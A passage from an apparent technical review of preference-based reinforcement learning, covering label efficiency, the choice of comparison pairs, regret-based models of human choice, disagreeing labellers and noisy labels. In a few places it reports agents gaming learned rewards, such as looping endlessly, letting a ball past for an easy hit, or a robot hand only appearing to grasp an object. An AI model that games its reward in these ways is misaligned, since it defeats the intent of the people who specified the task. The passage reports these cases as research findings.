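for a constant C that does not depend on T. The average loss per round is therefore at most C × d / √T. Keeping this bound below some small ε takes about (C × d / ε)² labels, so halving the tolerated loss requires four times as many labels, and so does doubling the number of features. Little improvement is possible in general, because even learners that see numerical rewards have a known lower limit of order d√T in closely related problems.

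The proof makes the same assumptions as the regret bound for PBRR: the features are known, the weights and features have known limits, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that the learner knows how the environment responds to each action. A second theorem does not need this last assumption, because the learner estimates the environment's behaviour from its own runs. Its bound has extra terms that grow with the number of states and actions.

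The constant C can be very large because it grows with κ, which is 1 divided by the logistic curve's smallest slope over the possible differences in return. If two returns can differ by 10, that slope is about 0.000045 and κ is about 22,000. Comparing an excellent run with a terrible one almost always gives the same answer, which reveals little about the size of the gap. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the number of labels grows than for predicting the number.

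The guarantee doesn't cover the neural networks used in most experiments, which have to learn their features from the same labels. Treating every network parameter as a feature would make d² extremely large, and the return still wouldn't be a weighted sum of those features. Like the analysed version of PBRR, the algorithm is also impractical for all but tiny problems, because it has to search all policies that could still be the best.

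### Getting more from each label

The 2017 system discarded the agent's experience after each update, so the agent needed a great deal of new experience while the person kept supervising it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two changes. The first was to reuse old steps with recalculated rewards, so each new label can affect what the agent learns from its entire history.

The second change was to let the agent explore before anyone labels anything. An untrained agent twitches at random, and people can't say much about which of two twitches is better. For its first 10,000 steps, a PEBBLE agent instead earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

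exploration reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest state visited so far)

The agent learns to produce varied, coherent movements, so the first comparisons show visibly different behaviours. A boat trained this way might sail up the river, turn and circle before the person sees the first pair.

With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three simulated tasks where two- or four-legged robots had to walk or run. The researchers' modernised version of the 2017 system did not match its own counterpart trained on the true reward, even with more labels. On the four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards greatly improved performance, and the exploration phase improved it further.

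Lee and colleagues also labelled some pairs themselves. With 50 labels they taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip, for which Christiano and colleagues had used 900. In a standard benchmark, the hand-written reward gave the maximum score to a two-legged robot that walked on one leg. With 200 labels, Lee and colleagues trained the robot to walk on two. These results are impressive, but the method's designers both gave the labels and judged the outcome.

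*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two ways of producing extra training data for PEBBLE's reward model. In pseudo-labelling, the reward model predicts which clip in an unlabelled pair would be preferred, and training treats the prediction as a label if its probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task, so the predicted returns had to differ by at least 4.6 or 6.9. Cropping shortens both clips in a labelled pair and keeps the label, because a person who prefers one 50-step clip to another would probably also prefer steps 3–47 of the first to steps 5–49 of the second. The cropped clips must have the same length because the model compares total rewards.

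With a few hundred scripted labels, SURF reached a success rate of about 100% on a robot-arm task where PEBBLE alone reached about 50%. But neither addition obtains new information from the person. Pseudo-labels help only if the reward model's most confident predictions are usually right. If the model strongly overrated circling, its pseudo-labels would favour circling and reinforce the mistake. Cropping can also remove the moment that decided the person's choice, such as the boat's repeat pass. Ibarz and colleagues had tried another way of learning from unlabelled frames on Atari, but it barely reduced the number of labels needed and made training less stable.

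Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), published by Liu and colleagues in 2022, uses both the labels and the performance of the agent's Q-function to train the reward model. The Q-function estimates the return that will follow each action. A reward model can fit a few labels and still guide the agent poorly, and the Q-function's performance is meant to reveal when this happens.

### Recent label budgets

These methods use most of their labels to learn which features matter. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) learns the features beforehand from recorded behaviour, without any labels. It trains a network to describe each state by up to a few hundred numbers that help predict where different policies will lead. It then assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. This resembles the setting of Pacchiano and colleagues, except that the features come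 from pre-training. The preference labels determine the weights, which are also given to a pre-trained policy to set its behaviour. Finally, the method adjusts the network to the task.

With 2,000 scripted labels, the method beat five others on average in each of four groups of simulated tasks. Two of the other methods could choose which pairs to ask about, while this one used a fixed set. Cutting the number of labels from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by only about 10% on four tasks with a four-legged robot. The results were closer on smaller tests with human labels. The method scored 89 against 75 for the best alternative on one data set of a robotic hand turning a pen, 70 against 76 on another, and 71% against 70% on a button-pressing task.

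The reduction in labels depends on the recorded trajectories. When the goal lay in a corner that the recorded agent had rarely visited, the method scored 6 out of roughly 1,000, and more labels would not have made up for the missing experience.

| Source | Year | Labels | Who gave them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | 700 | People | Nearly matched training on the true reward in eight robot tasks |
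| Lee and colleagues | 2021 | 1,400 | Scripted teacher | Matched training on the true reward in three walking and running tasks |
| Lee and colleagues | 2021 | 50–200 | The researchers | Taught new behaviours, which they judged by eye |
| Park and colleagues | 2022 | A few hundred | Scripted teacher | About 100% success on an arm task, against about 50% for PEBBLE |
| Yang and colleagues | 2026 | 200 | Scripted teacher | About 10% below the result with 2,000 labels |

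The tasks and starting points differ, so the table is not a ranking. It does suggest that a few hundred good labels can be enough for a simulated robot task if the agent has other information, such as the rough hand-written reward in the 500-label tests of Residual Reward Models.

In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) instead spread the labels over many tasks. They train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on preferences from a family of tasks. For a new task, the network receives a few comparisons as input and adapts its behaviour without further training. In navigation and robot control, it performed about as well as similar networks trained with rewards. The total number of labels may be no smaller than before, so this saves effort only for someone with many related tasks. The method also assumes that the new task comes from the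 same family as the training tasks.

### Choosing which pairs to show

Since a label is worth more when the answer is hard to predict, it seems wasteful to pick pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each of three reward models predict the winner, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Suppose the three models give these probabilities that the first clip will win:

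| Pair | Predictions | Average | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling and racing | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.35 bits |
| Two similar laps | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Racing and drifting | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 bits |

The last column shows how much the answer would reveal, on average, about which of the three models is right. It equals the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the separate predictions. In the first row, these are H(0.5) = 1 bit and 0.65 bits. Disagreement and expected information are both higher for the first pair than for the others. PEBBLE normally used a simpler rule, entropy sampling, which selects pairs whose averaged prediction is near 0.5. That rule ranks the first two pairs equally, even though every model predicts that either choice is equally likely in the second.

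Information about the reward isn't always useful to the agent. For example, comparing two ways of drifting may reveal a lot about the reward for drifting, but it won't improve the behaviour of a boat that has stopped drifting. Ideally, an algorithm would choose pairs by their expected value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the agent's performance. Calculating this exactly would require updating the reward model, retraining the agent and measuring the result for each possible answer to each candidate pair. Lee and colleagues call this intractable, and Christiano and colleagues left it to future work.

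A simple substitute is to ask about behaviour close to the current policy's. The agent's next update depends mostly on how the reward model scores what the agent does now, so mistakes about behaviour it has abandoned matter less. In 2024, Hu and colleagues used the term "query-policy misalignment" for queries about behaviour far from the current policy's. Christiano and colleagues tested an extreme case in 2017 by collecting labels only at the start of training. Some of their Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

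Clips drawn only from the current policy may all contain the same fault. PBRR addresses this by comparing the current policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy. The algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues combines relevance and uncertainty by taking the policies that could still be the best and comparing the two it is least sure about.

The evidence for selecting pairs by disagreement is weak:

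- In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared disagreement with random choice in their robot and Atari tasks, and found that disagreement made performance worse in some of them. They called their rule a crude approximation.
- In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues found that it did no better than random choice on Atari. Since training several reward models also slowed down the updates, they went back to a single model and random pairs.
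- In 2021, Lee and colleagues found that both disagreement and entropy sampling beat random choice on a four-legged robot. On two simpler robots, neither brought any extra gain.

One possible reason is that three networks trained on overlapping labels can share the same mistake, so their predictions agree on the pairs that most need a label. Their predictions may also disagree about unusual clips that have little to do with the task. Random choice was also a stronger baseline than it sounds, because Ibarz and colleagues drew their random clips from the agent's latest behaviour, which made them relevant to the current policy.

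Changing the behaviour available for comparison has helped more consistently than improving how pairs are selected from existing clips. PEBBLE's exploration phase, the Atari demonstrations and PBRR's reference policy all change the available behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, no selection rule could have found an informative pair if the agent had never reached anything worth comparing.

### Asking a vision-language model instead of a person

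A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text, so it can answer the question in place of a person. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) used one to train simulated robots without human labels. Like the repair methods, CoRe adds a learned residual reward to a written one, called the formal reward.

The formal reward is a short program. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives a description of the task and of the variables it may use, and writes four versions in each of five rounds. Earlier methods of this kind train a policy on every version and keep the one that best completes the task. CoRe uses that test only to choose the initial version. Afterwards it keeps the version that agrees with the most preference labels collected so far, which is much quicker because it doesn't train policies on the rejected versions.

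The residual reward is a neural network that scores images. To label a pair of clips, CoRe does the following:

1. It reduces each clip to a few frames, three for the arm tasks, and sends them to Gemini 2.0 Flash with the task description, a picture of the starting situation and a picture of the finished task.
2. The vision-language model describes each frame and rates its progress from 0 to 1.
3. A second prompt asks which clip gets closer to completing the task and allows "no preference" as an answer.
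4. The residual network trains on the preferences with the usual cross-entropy loss. An extra term encourages it to distribute reward over the frames in line with the progress ratings.

The ratings help with credit assignment by indicating which frames probably earned the label.

CoRe used 500 labels for each of seven robot-arm tasks and 150 to 200 for three tasks with cloth, rope or water. On the arm tasks, its average success rate was 99.0%, nearly the same as the 99.3% for the benchmark's detailed, hand-written reward. Eureka, which relies on reward programs alone, reached 75.5%. RL-VLM-F, which learns from a vision-language model's comparisons of single images, reached 56.8% with 5,000 labels per task. The averages cover three training runs per task. Ni and colleagues also ran policies on a real robot arm, which opened a drawer in 90% of 20 attempts, turned a dial in 70% and hammered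 in a nail in 80%.

In the simulated hammer task, the formal reward alone led to 54% success, the residual alone to 49%, and both together to 98%. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the newer GPT-5.4 raised success with the formal reward alone by less than one percentage point. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash raised success with the residual alone to 63%, at six times the cost. The full method reached 89% success with Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, but Video-LLaVA, another open-weight model, could not produce reliable labels.

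A full run with labels of this kind cost $0.37 on average, including the reward programs, which is less than a tenth of a cent per label. Christiano and colleagues estimate that a human label costs about seven times as much at the US minimum wage. The number of labels therefore matters less than what they mean and how often they are right. In CoRe's tests, the vision-language model picked the clip with more progress in only 51.5% of pairs, though most of its other answers were "no preference" rather than errors.

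The setup also made labelling easier than it would be in other settings. The researchers hid the robot arm in the images, pointed the camera at the objects and supplied a picture of the finished task. No single picture could show success at doing a backflip, or at racing a boat with consideration for others.

A greater loss is that the labels measure only progress towards a goal somebody has already specified. The prompt tells the vision-language model to prefer the clip whose final frame looks closer to the finished task, and to ignore the background and unrelated movements. A person comparing the same clips might object that the arm moved dangerously fast or knocked something over, even if nobody had thought to mention speed or breakages beforehand. Catching such problems is the main reason to ask people to correct a reward, and this prompt leaves them out of the comparison.

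This could matter in the hammer task. Ni and colleagues warn that rewards selected for task completion can lead a robot to strike the nail with the handle, and they use preferences to avoid this. But the question they use to collect those preferences is also about completion. If two clips ended with the nail equally deep, but the robot used the hammer's head in the first and its handle in the second, the question would give no reason to prefer the first.

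A different prompt could ask about style, safety or side effects, but someone would first have to think of them. The resulting labels would also need a different test, because Ni and colleagues compared their labels with measured task progress rather than with the choices of people who watched the same clips.

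## Do people's choices reflect the reward they have in mind?

A prompt can tell a vision-language model exactly what to judge, but people judge in their own way, so an algorithm that learns from their choices has to assume how they make them. Most algorithms assume that people compare returns. If people choose differently, a reward model can fit every label and still be wrong, because the rewards that fit their choices may differ from the rewards they had in mind.

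### Return and regret

Suppose a boat earns 10 points for finishing and 2 for hitting a buoy, with no discounting. Two clips start at the same fork in a river. In clip A, the boat turns into a side channel, hits the buoy and gets stuck for good. In clip B, it stays in the main channel, hits nothing and is just short of the finish line when the clip ends. The returns are 2 and 0, so the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of 0.88 that a person will choose clip A, even though almost anyone watching would choose clip B.

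Segment regret accounts for this choice. It measures how much of the best achievable return the boat lost during the clip:

regret(σ) = V*(start) − [R(σ) + V*(end)]

Here R(σ) is the true return within the segment, and V*(s) is the return the best policy would collect from state s onwards. At the fork, V* is 10. Clip A has a regret of 10 − (2 + 0) = 8, and clip B has 10 − (0 + 10) = 0. If people choose by the difference in regret, the same logistic curve gives clip B a probability above 0.99 of being chosen.

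An algorithm that assumes people judge clips by return can still fit this label by lowering the rewards in clip A or raising those in clip B until B has the higher total. For example, it could penalise hitting buoys, even though the person likes those hits and objected only to the boat getting stuck.

The formula above applies when each action always has the same result. When results depend on chance, segment regret measures each action by its average result. For example, someone who judges by regret disapproves of buying a lottery ticket even if it wins, while someone who judges by return approves of buying one that wins.

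*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, which proposed this account, proves that an unlimited number of choices based on regret reveals which policies are best, even if people never make mistakes. Choices based on return may not, as the paper's example of a safe action and a gamble showed. A person who judges by regret would rank both of the gamble's outcomes above the safe action if the gamble is worth taking and below it otherwise, so their choices would reveal whether to take it.

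The regret account assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour. A person who didn't know the side channel was a dead end might well choose clip A.

### The delivery game

The same paper tested both accounts on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who judged a delivery van moving through a 10×10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the run. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick, and some squares held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1.

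Each worker learned these rules by driving the van on practice maps, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Since the researchers had taught everyone the reward, they could calculate each segment's return and regret and check which one predicted the choices. They excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Random guessing gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to giving people's actual answers probabilities of roughly 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57. Regret explains people's choices better than return does, but it still leaves much of what they chose unexplained.

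The researchers also trained reward models on different numbers of these labels. With about 18 to 90 labels, models trained on the assumption that people choose by regret led to near-optimal driving more often than models trained on the assumption that they choose by return. With about 180 or more labels, both kinds of model always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the return-based method, which did worse than random driving without them.

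This is a single toy task, and the researchers who ran it had also proposed the regret account. The result is still a problem for the return account, because the game had explicit dollar amounts that people could add up. People have even less reason to judge by a sum in a task without visible amounts.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, what does an algorithm that assumes return learn from them? Knox and colleagues point out that both accounts add up one number per step and put the difference between the two totals through the same logistic curve. Under return, that number is the reward. Under regret, it is the optimal advantage,

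A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

where Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then acting optimally. The advantage is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. An algorithm fitted to choices made by regret therefore learns an approximation of the advantage, and the designer then uses it as a reward.

Using the exact advantage as a reward does no harm. No action scores above 0, so an agent gets the highest possible total by taking a best action at every step. When actions have deterministic results and γ = 1, the advantage equals the true reward plus a potential-based term whose potential is V*. Using the advantage as a reward can also speed up learning, because each step's score already reflects its long-term consequences. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why methods that assume people choose by return work so well.

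The harm comes from a constant added to every step's reward, which comparisons of equal-length clips can't determine. Suppose a boat loses a point for every step until it finishes. A step towards the finish has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2, because the boat wastes that step and another to undo it. Adding 1.5 to both gives 1.5 and −0.5, which fit the labels equally well. But if these are used as rewards, one step back and one step forward earn 1 point in total, so the best policy is to sail back and forth forever. If the constant is too low, the agent ends the run as soon as it can, which is bad if the run ends when a robot falls over.

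Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, with labels from a scripted teacher that judged by regret. In each of 1,080 runs, they compared training an agent with the learned function as its reward against taking the highest-scoring action in each state. The constant doesn't affect the second approach, because it raises every action's score equally. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the better approach was the one predicted from whether the agent could gain by looping and whether the best policy ended the episode.

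An advantage also depends on the environment in which people judged the behaviour. If someone dredged the side channel so that boats could get through, the true reward would stay the same, but the learned function would still penalise entering it.

The mistake makes the correction term in reward repair harder to learn. If people judge short clips by regret, a correction that could have been simple must also reproduce the change in V* between the start and end of every clip, and learning those changes takes more labels.

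### Changing what labellers see, learn and answer

Designers can also keep their assumption and try to make people's choices fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game. They compared each group's choices with a control group's.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Did choices fit return better? | Did choices fit regret better? |
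|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each segment's return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people on the delivery game, then tested them on a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

Displaying the numbers requires knowing the true reward, so it only shows that people can be influenced. Training people and rewording the question are both practical. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage them to judge by regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

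Training in regret may have failed to carry over to the second game because it was tiring. People trained in regret reported more trouble focusing than people trained in return. There was also less room for improvement, since in the second game the choices of people with no special training already fitted regret better than the choices of people trained in return fitted return.

Labels that fitted the assumption better usually produced a better reward, even when the only change was the question people were asked. The exception was the group trained to judge by return and tested on the same game. Their choices fitted return much better than the control group's, but the reward learned from them led to worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the features of a reward that comparisons of return do not determine.

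These interventions may change people's answers as well as clarify them. The study couldn't detect this, because the participants had no wishes of their own about the van and were applying a reward that the researchers had just taught them. In real use, a person may think that a robot arm is moving dangerously fast. If asked which path has better immediate outcomes, they may ignore the speed because nothing has gone wrong yet. Their label would then fit the return model but leave out their concern about the speed.

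People may also interpret a question differently than the researchers intended. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked ten people which path they would "prefer to start with", to get them to consider where the van ended up as well as what it earned. Instead, the answers shifted significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck.

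However, no question is neutral. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare preference labels to survey answers, which depend on how the survey is designed, and cite evidence that people change their answers when they think these will train a system. When people are asked which path they prefer, each person picks their own criterion, and the answer doesn't record which one. It might be better to ask more than one question. For example, asking about both outcomes and decisions can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it and that buying the ticket was still a mistake.

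### Short clips and whole runs

The choice between return and regret matters most for short clips. Two complete runs from the same starting state have the same V*(start), and V*(end) is 0 because no reward follows the end of a run. If outcomes don't depend on chance, the difference in regret equals the difference in return, and the two accounts predict the same choices. This is a point in favour of methods such as PBRR that compare whole runs.

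A short clip can leave out the consequences of what it shows. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives an example with two cars near a brick wall. One car scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash, while the other is about to hit the wall when the clip ends. Only the scrape reduces the reward within the clip, so the car that is about to crash has the higher return. To choose sensibly, people have to predict what happens next, and their predictions may differ.

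Whole runs show these consequences, but they take longer to watch, and a single label covers hundreds of steps. People may also remember some moments better than others. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preference Transformer* that striking events count for more in people's judgements and that earlier events affect how people see later ones. Their reward model therefore scores each step in the context of the steps before it and predicts choices from a weighted sum of these scores.

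They labelled the clips themselves, and the 1,000 comparisons for each of the larger mazes took one to two hours. On four maze tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, their method scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for the standard reward model and 59 for the benchmark's own reward. In the clips they examined, the weights peaked when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. The method also taught a one-legged robot to do double backflips from 300 comparisons. The standard model failed because its reward depends only on the current state and action, which don't show how many times the robot has already rotated.

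These results don't prove that people give striking moments more weight. The method also did well with a scripted teacher that counted every step equally, so part of its success probably comes from assigning credit better. On robot-arm tasks, its success rate was 75%, barely above the standard model's 73%.

There is little direct evidence on how long clips should be. Yang and colleagues got similar results with 25-step and 200-step clips on most of their walking tasks, although they had expected longer clips to help. This is perhaps because walking is repetitive. In a maze, they found that 25-step clips were often too short to show whether the agent was heading for the goal. A scripted teacher labelled all these clips by return, so the comparison doesn't show how well people understand clips of either length.

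### Human labels that contradict the benchmark

In June 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that many human labels disagree with the reward they are supposed to reflect. They had tested their method on two pen-turning data sets from the Adroit benchmark, and 60% of the human labels in one and 55% in the other contradicted the benchmark's reward.

Yang and colleagues treat these contradictions as noise. Careless labelling would explain them, since someone who pressed keys at random would contradict the reward about half the time. With only 100 pairs of clips in the data, anything from 40 to 60 contradictions would then be unremarkable. To test the effect of noise, they corrupted scripted labels for a simulated four-legged robot. The performance of every method they tested fell as the share of wrong labels approached 50%.

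People may instead have judged by something the benchmark's reward omits, such as how steadily the hand held the pen. They could also have had the benchmark's exact reward in mind but judged by regret. A person might choose a clip that ends with the pen about to reach its target, even if the hand collected less reward during the clip. A count of contradictions with the reward total would include that choice as an error.

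Some evidence supports this reading. Yang and colleagues took the labels from the data released with *Preference Transformer*. In the experiments that paper describes, Kim and colleagues labelled the clips themselves. They knew the tasks well, yet their choices often differed from those of a scripted teacher that compared returns. In one maze example, the person considered the direction the robot was heading and the scripted teacher did not. If the same people labelled the pen clips, carelessness is a less likely explanation.

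The policies that Yang and colleagues trained on the pen labels scored well, perhaps better than random labels would allow, but the pre-training on recorded behaviour might produce a good score by itself. Training on the same clips with shuffled labels would show how much the labels contributed. Showing people the same pairs twice would help distinguish careless labellers, who would often contradict themselves, from people with a different criterion, who would mostly repeat their answers.

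Until someone runs such tests, it's unclear whether these labels are bad or the benchmark is a poor measure of what people want. If the benchmark is the problem, a method that "corrects" the labels to match it would remove the objections that human feedback is meant to supply.

### When people disagree with each other

Even careful labellers may want different things. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a fast-walking robot and 40% prefer a smooth one, all strongly. A single reward model fits these labels best by giving the fast clip a probability of 0.6, which requires a difference in return of only 0.4. It would learn the same rewards if everyone had only a slight preference for speed. Even though the difference is small, a policy trained on these rewards will always make the robot walk fast if it can't be both fast and smooth.

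*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reward model with four, called experts, that share part of their network. Another network sets how much weight each expert's reward gets for each trajectory. On one task, one expert seemed to specialise in a stable gait and another in moving forward.

With labels from 100 people, PrefMoE scored 84 on average across six simulated walking and running tasks, compared with 77 for the same design with a single expert. The difference almost disappeared when the same number of labels came from only 10 people. On five robot-arm tasks with 10 labellers, PrefMoE averaged 75% and the single-expert version, which did better at opening a door, averaged 73%. This suggests that the extra experts help mainly when the labellers are diverse.

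However, the weights depend on the trajectory and not on who is judging it. PrefMoE can learn that people care about stability in some situations and speed in others, but if two people disagree about the same pair of clips, it predicts the same preference for both.

PREC, a method published in July 2026, keeps the different answers separate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, designed it for products such as powered exoskeletons, where regulators require extensive checks. Testing a separate policy for every user would be impractical, so PREC trains a small number of policies and the company chooses how many:

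1. Train a network to predict how the robot will move, using everyone's trajectories and no labels.
2. Assign each user to the group whose reward model best explains their labels.
3. Retrain each group's reward model, mainly on its own members' labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train one policy for each group.

In tests of PREC on four simulated walking and running tasks, 30 scripted users marked 50 or 100 clips each as good or bad. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as energy use, posture and a regular gait. When the labels contained no errors, dividing the users into three or five groups satisfied them better than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user, both on average and among the worst-off 30%. A shared policy neglects minorities, and 50 labels are too few to learn one person's reward reliably.

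Some users still did badly. On the four-legged robot task, average satisfaction was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.17 among the worst-off 30%. The scripted users were easier to group than people might be, because they all cared about the same three qualities and differed only in how much weight they gave each one. The researchers have yet to try the method with human labels.

Grouping suits an exoskeleton because one person wears it. A delivery robot on a pavement behaves the same way towards everyone who passes, so its operator still has to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences.

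## What happens when some labels are wrong?

A label can contradict a benchmark because the person wants something the benchmark omits, or because the person made a mistake. People press the wrong key, confuse the left and right clips, or miss a collision at the edge of the screen. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and, often more, on whether the mistakes are spread evenly across all comparisons or concentrated in one kind.

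### Random flips

Suppose a careful person would prefer clip A to clip B with probability p, and a share e of all labels then comes out reversed, whatever the clips show. This share is the flip rate. A label in favour of A can arise in two ways: the person preferred A and the label is correct, or the person preferred B and the label is reversed. The probability of such a label is therefore

(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

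With p = 0.95 and e = 0.2, the label favors clip A with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 0.77. An algorithm that ignores flips will fit the Bradley-Terry model to 0.77. In that model, a probability p corresponds to a return difference of ln(p / (1 − p)), so the inferred gap between the clips falls from 2.94 to 1.21. Clip A still has the higher inferred return, and the order of every pair is preserved as long as e is below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above it every preference reverses.

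Random flips can still change the best policy, because they shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. With 20% flips, the observed probability that people prefer the better clip can't exceed 0.8, so no inferred gap can exceed 1.39. Suppose that a boat loses 5 points for hitting a rock and 1 for each slow stretch of river, and that people compare clips that differ in only one of these ways. The learned penalties are then 1.36 and 0.57. If the boat can avoid three slow stretches by hitting a rock, it will do so, because the learned penalty is 1.36 for the rock and 1.71 for the three stretches, although the true penalties are 5 and 3.

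If the flip rate is known, an algorithm can correct for this by using the formula above in its predictions. The 2017 system did so when it allowed for 10% random answers, which amounts to a flip rate of 0.05 because half of random answers are right by chance. Ibarz and colleagues used the same correction on Atari games.

Even with the correction, wrong labels increase the number of labels needed. For close comparisons, finding out which clip people prefer takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would without flips, where e is the flip rate. That is roughly 3 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. With too few labels, a neural network can memorise the wrong ones.

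### Errors that depend on the clips

Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly, since some comparisons are harder than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for language models but gives each pair its own flip rate. When flip rates vary like this, the overall rate is a poor guide to how much harm the wrong labels do.

For example, suppose people reverse 5% of ordinary comparisons between boats, but 70% of those in which a boat cuts a corner behind an island, out of the camera's view. If 10% of all pairs involve this shortcut, the overall flip rate is only 11.5%. But for these pairs, a true probability of 0.95 becomes −0.4 × 0.95 + 0.7 = 0.32, and the inferred gap is −0.75 instead of 2.94. The learned order is now reversed, and more labels with the same errors will only reinforce it. Training makes the problem worse because the boat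 will go behind the island more often. OpenAI's robot hand exploited a similar mistake when it only appeared to grasp the object.

Xu and colleagues estimate the probability that each pair's label is flipped, using features such as the lengths of the two texts, and use this estimate to adjust the loss. A label has no effect if the estimated probability is 0.5, and it pushes the reward in the opposite direction if the probability is higher.

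The labels alone can't separate a pair's flip rate from people's true preference. An observed probability of 0.32 could come from a true preference of 0.95 with 70% of labels flipped, or from a true preference of 0.05 with 30% flipped. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as comparisons with known answers or an assumption about which mistakes are likely.

### Scripted teachers with flaws

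To study wrong labels, researchers need to know which ones are wrong, so they mostly use scripted teachers. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with two walking tasks, two robot-arm tasks and a set of flawed teachers. Each flawed teacher differs in one way from a perfect teacher, which always picks the clip with the higher true return.

| Teacher | Rule |
|---|---|
| Random | Chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly when the returns are close |
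| Mistaken | Picks the clip with the higher return, then reverses 10% of its answers |
| Short-sighted | Multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both returns are below a threshold |
| Undecided | Calls a tie if the returns differ by less than a threshold |

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and a modernised version of the 2017 system. Both learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skipping and undecided teachers, but often did poorly with the random and mistaken ones. On the four-legged robot, the skipping and undecided teachers were more useful than the perfect one. Forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips may therefore do more harm than accepting a tie.

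These teachers leave out much of what makes people hard to learn from. They all start from the sum of the true reward over the clip, so none bases its preferences on regret or on anything the reward omits. The mistaken teacher errs equally often on easy and hard pairs, and its error rate does not rise with fatigue.

The short-sighted teacher comes closest to a person who overlooks the same kind of mistake every time. In a 50-step clip, it gives the first step 0.6% of the weight it gives the last, so it may prefer a boat that rams a pier at the start and then sails well to one that sails adequately throughout.

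Kim and colleagues compared labels from scripted teachers with labels from people. On some easy tasks, such as walking, the standard methods did better with the scripted labels. They concluded that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading and called for a benchmark designed for preference-based reinforcement learning.

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues estimated that their contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. They then had a scripted teacher make mistakes at various rates on the same nine Atari games. At the contractors' rates, the mistakes had little effect in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Few labels are informative in that game, so there were probably too few correct ones to outweigh the mistakes.

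B-Pref's mistaken teacher flipped labels at about the same rate as in the Atari experiments, but its errors did more damage. The Atari reward model allowed for flipped labels, and the Atari agents also had demonstrations to learn from. Either could explain the difference.

Mislabelling explained only part of the gap between the contractors and the scripted teacher. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit after the restart. These labels reflected a consistent preference, so correcting for random flips would not have changed what the agent learned from them.

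### Filtering out suspect labels

If some labels are wrong, an algorithm could try to find them and leave them out. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, do this by looking for labels that strongly contradict the reward model. They rely on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. RIME builds on PEBBLE and works as follows:

1. While the agent explores without labels, train the reward model to predict the exploration reward, so that it doesn't start from random values.
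2. Once labels arrive, calculate the loss on each one, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the chosen clip.
3. Keep the labels whose loss is below a lower threshold.
4. Reverse the labels whose loss is above an upper threshold of 3 ln 10, or about 6.9. The model gave these choices a probability of less than 0.001.
5. Ignore the labels in between, train on the rest, and sort all the labels again at the next training step.

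The lower threshold is based on the smallest loss a wrong label can have. Suppose the model's loss on correct labels is never more than 0.2. The model then gives the better clip a probability of at least 0.82 and the worse clip at most 0.18. A label that wrongly favours the worse clip therefore has a loss of at least −ln 0.18, or about 1.7.

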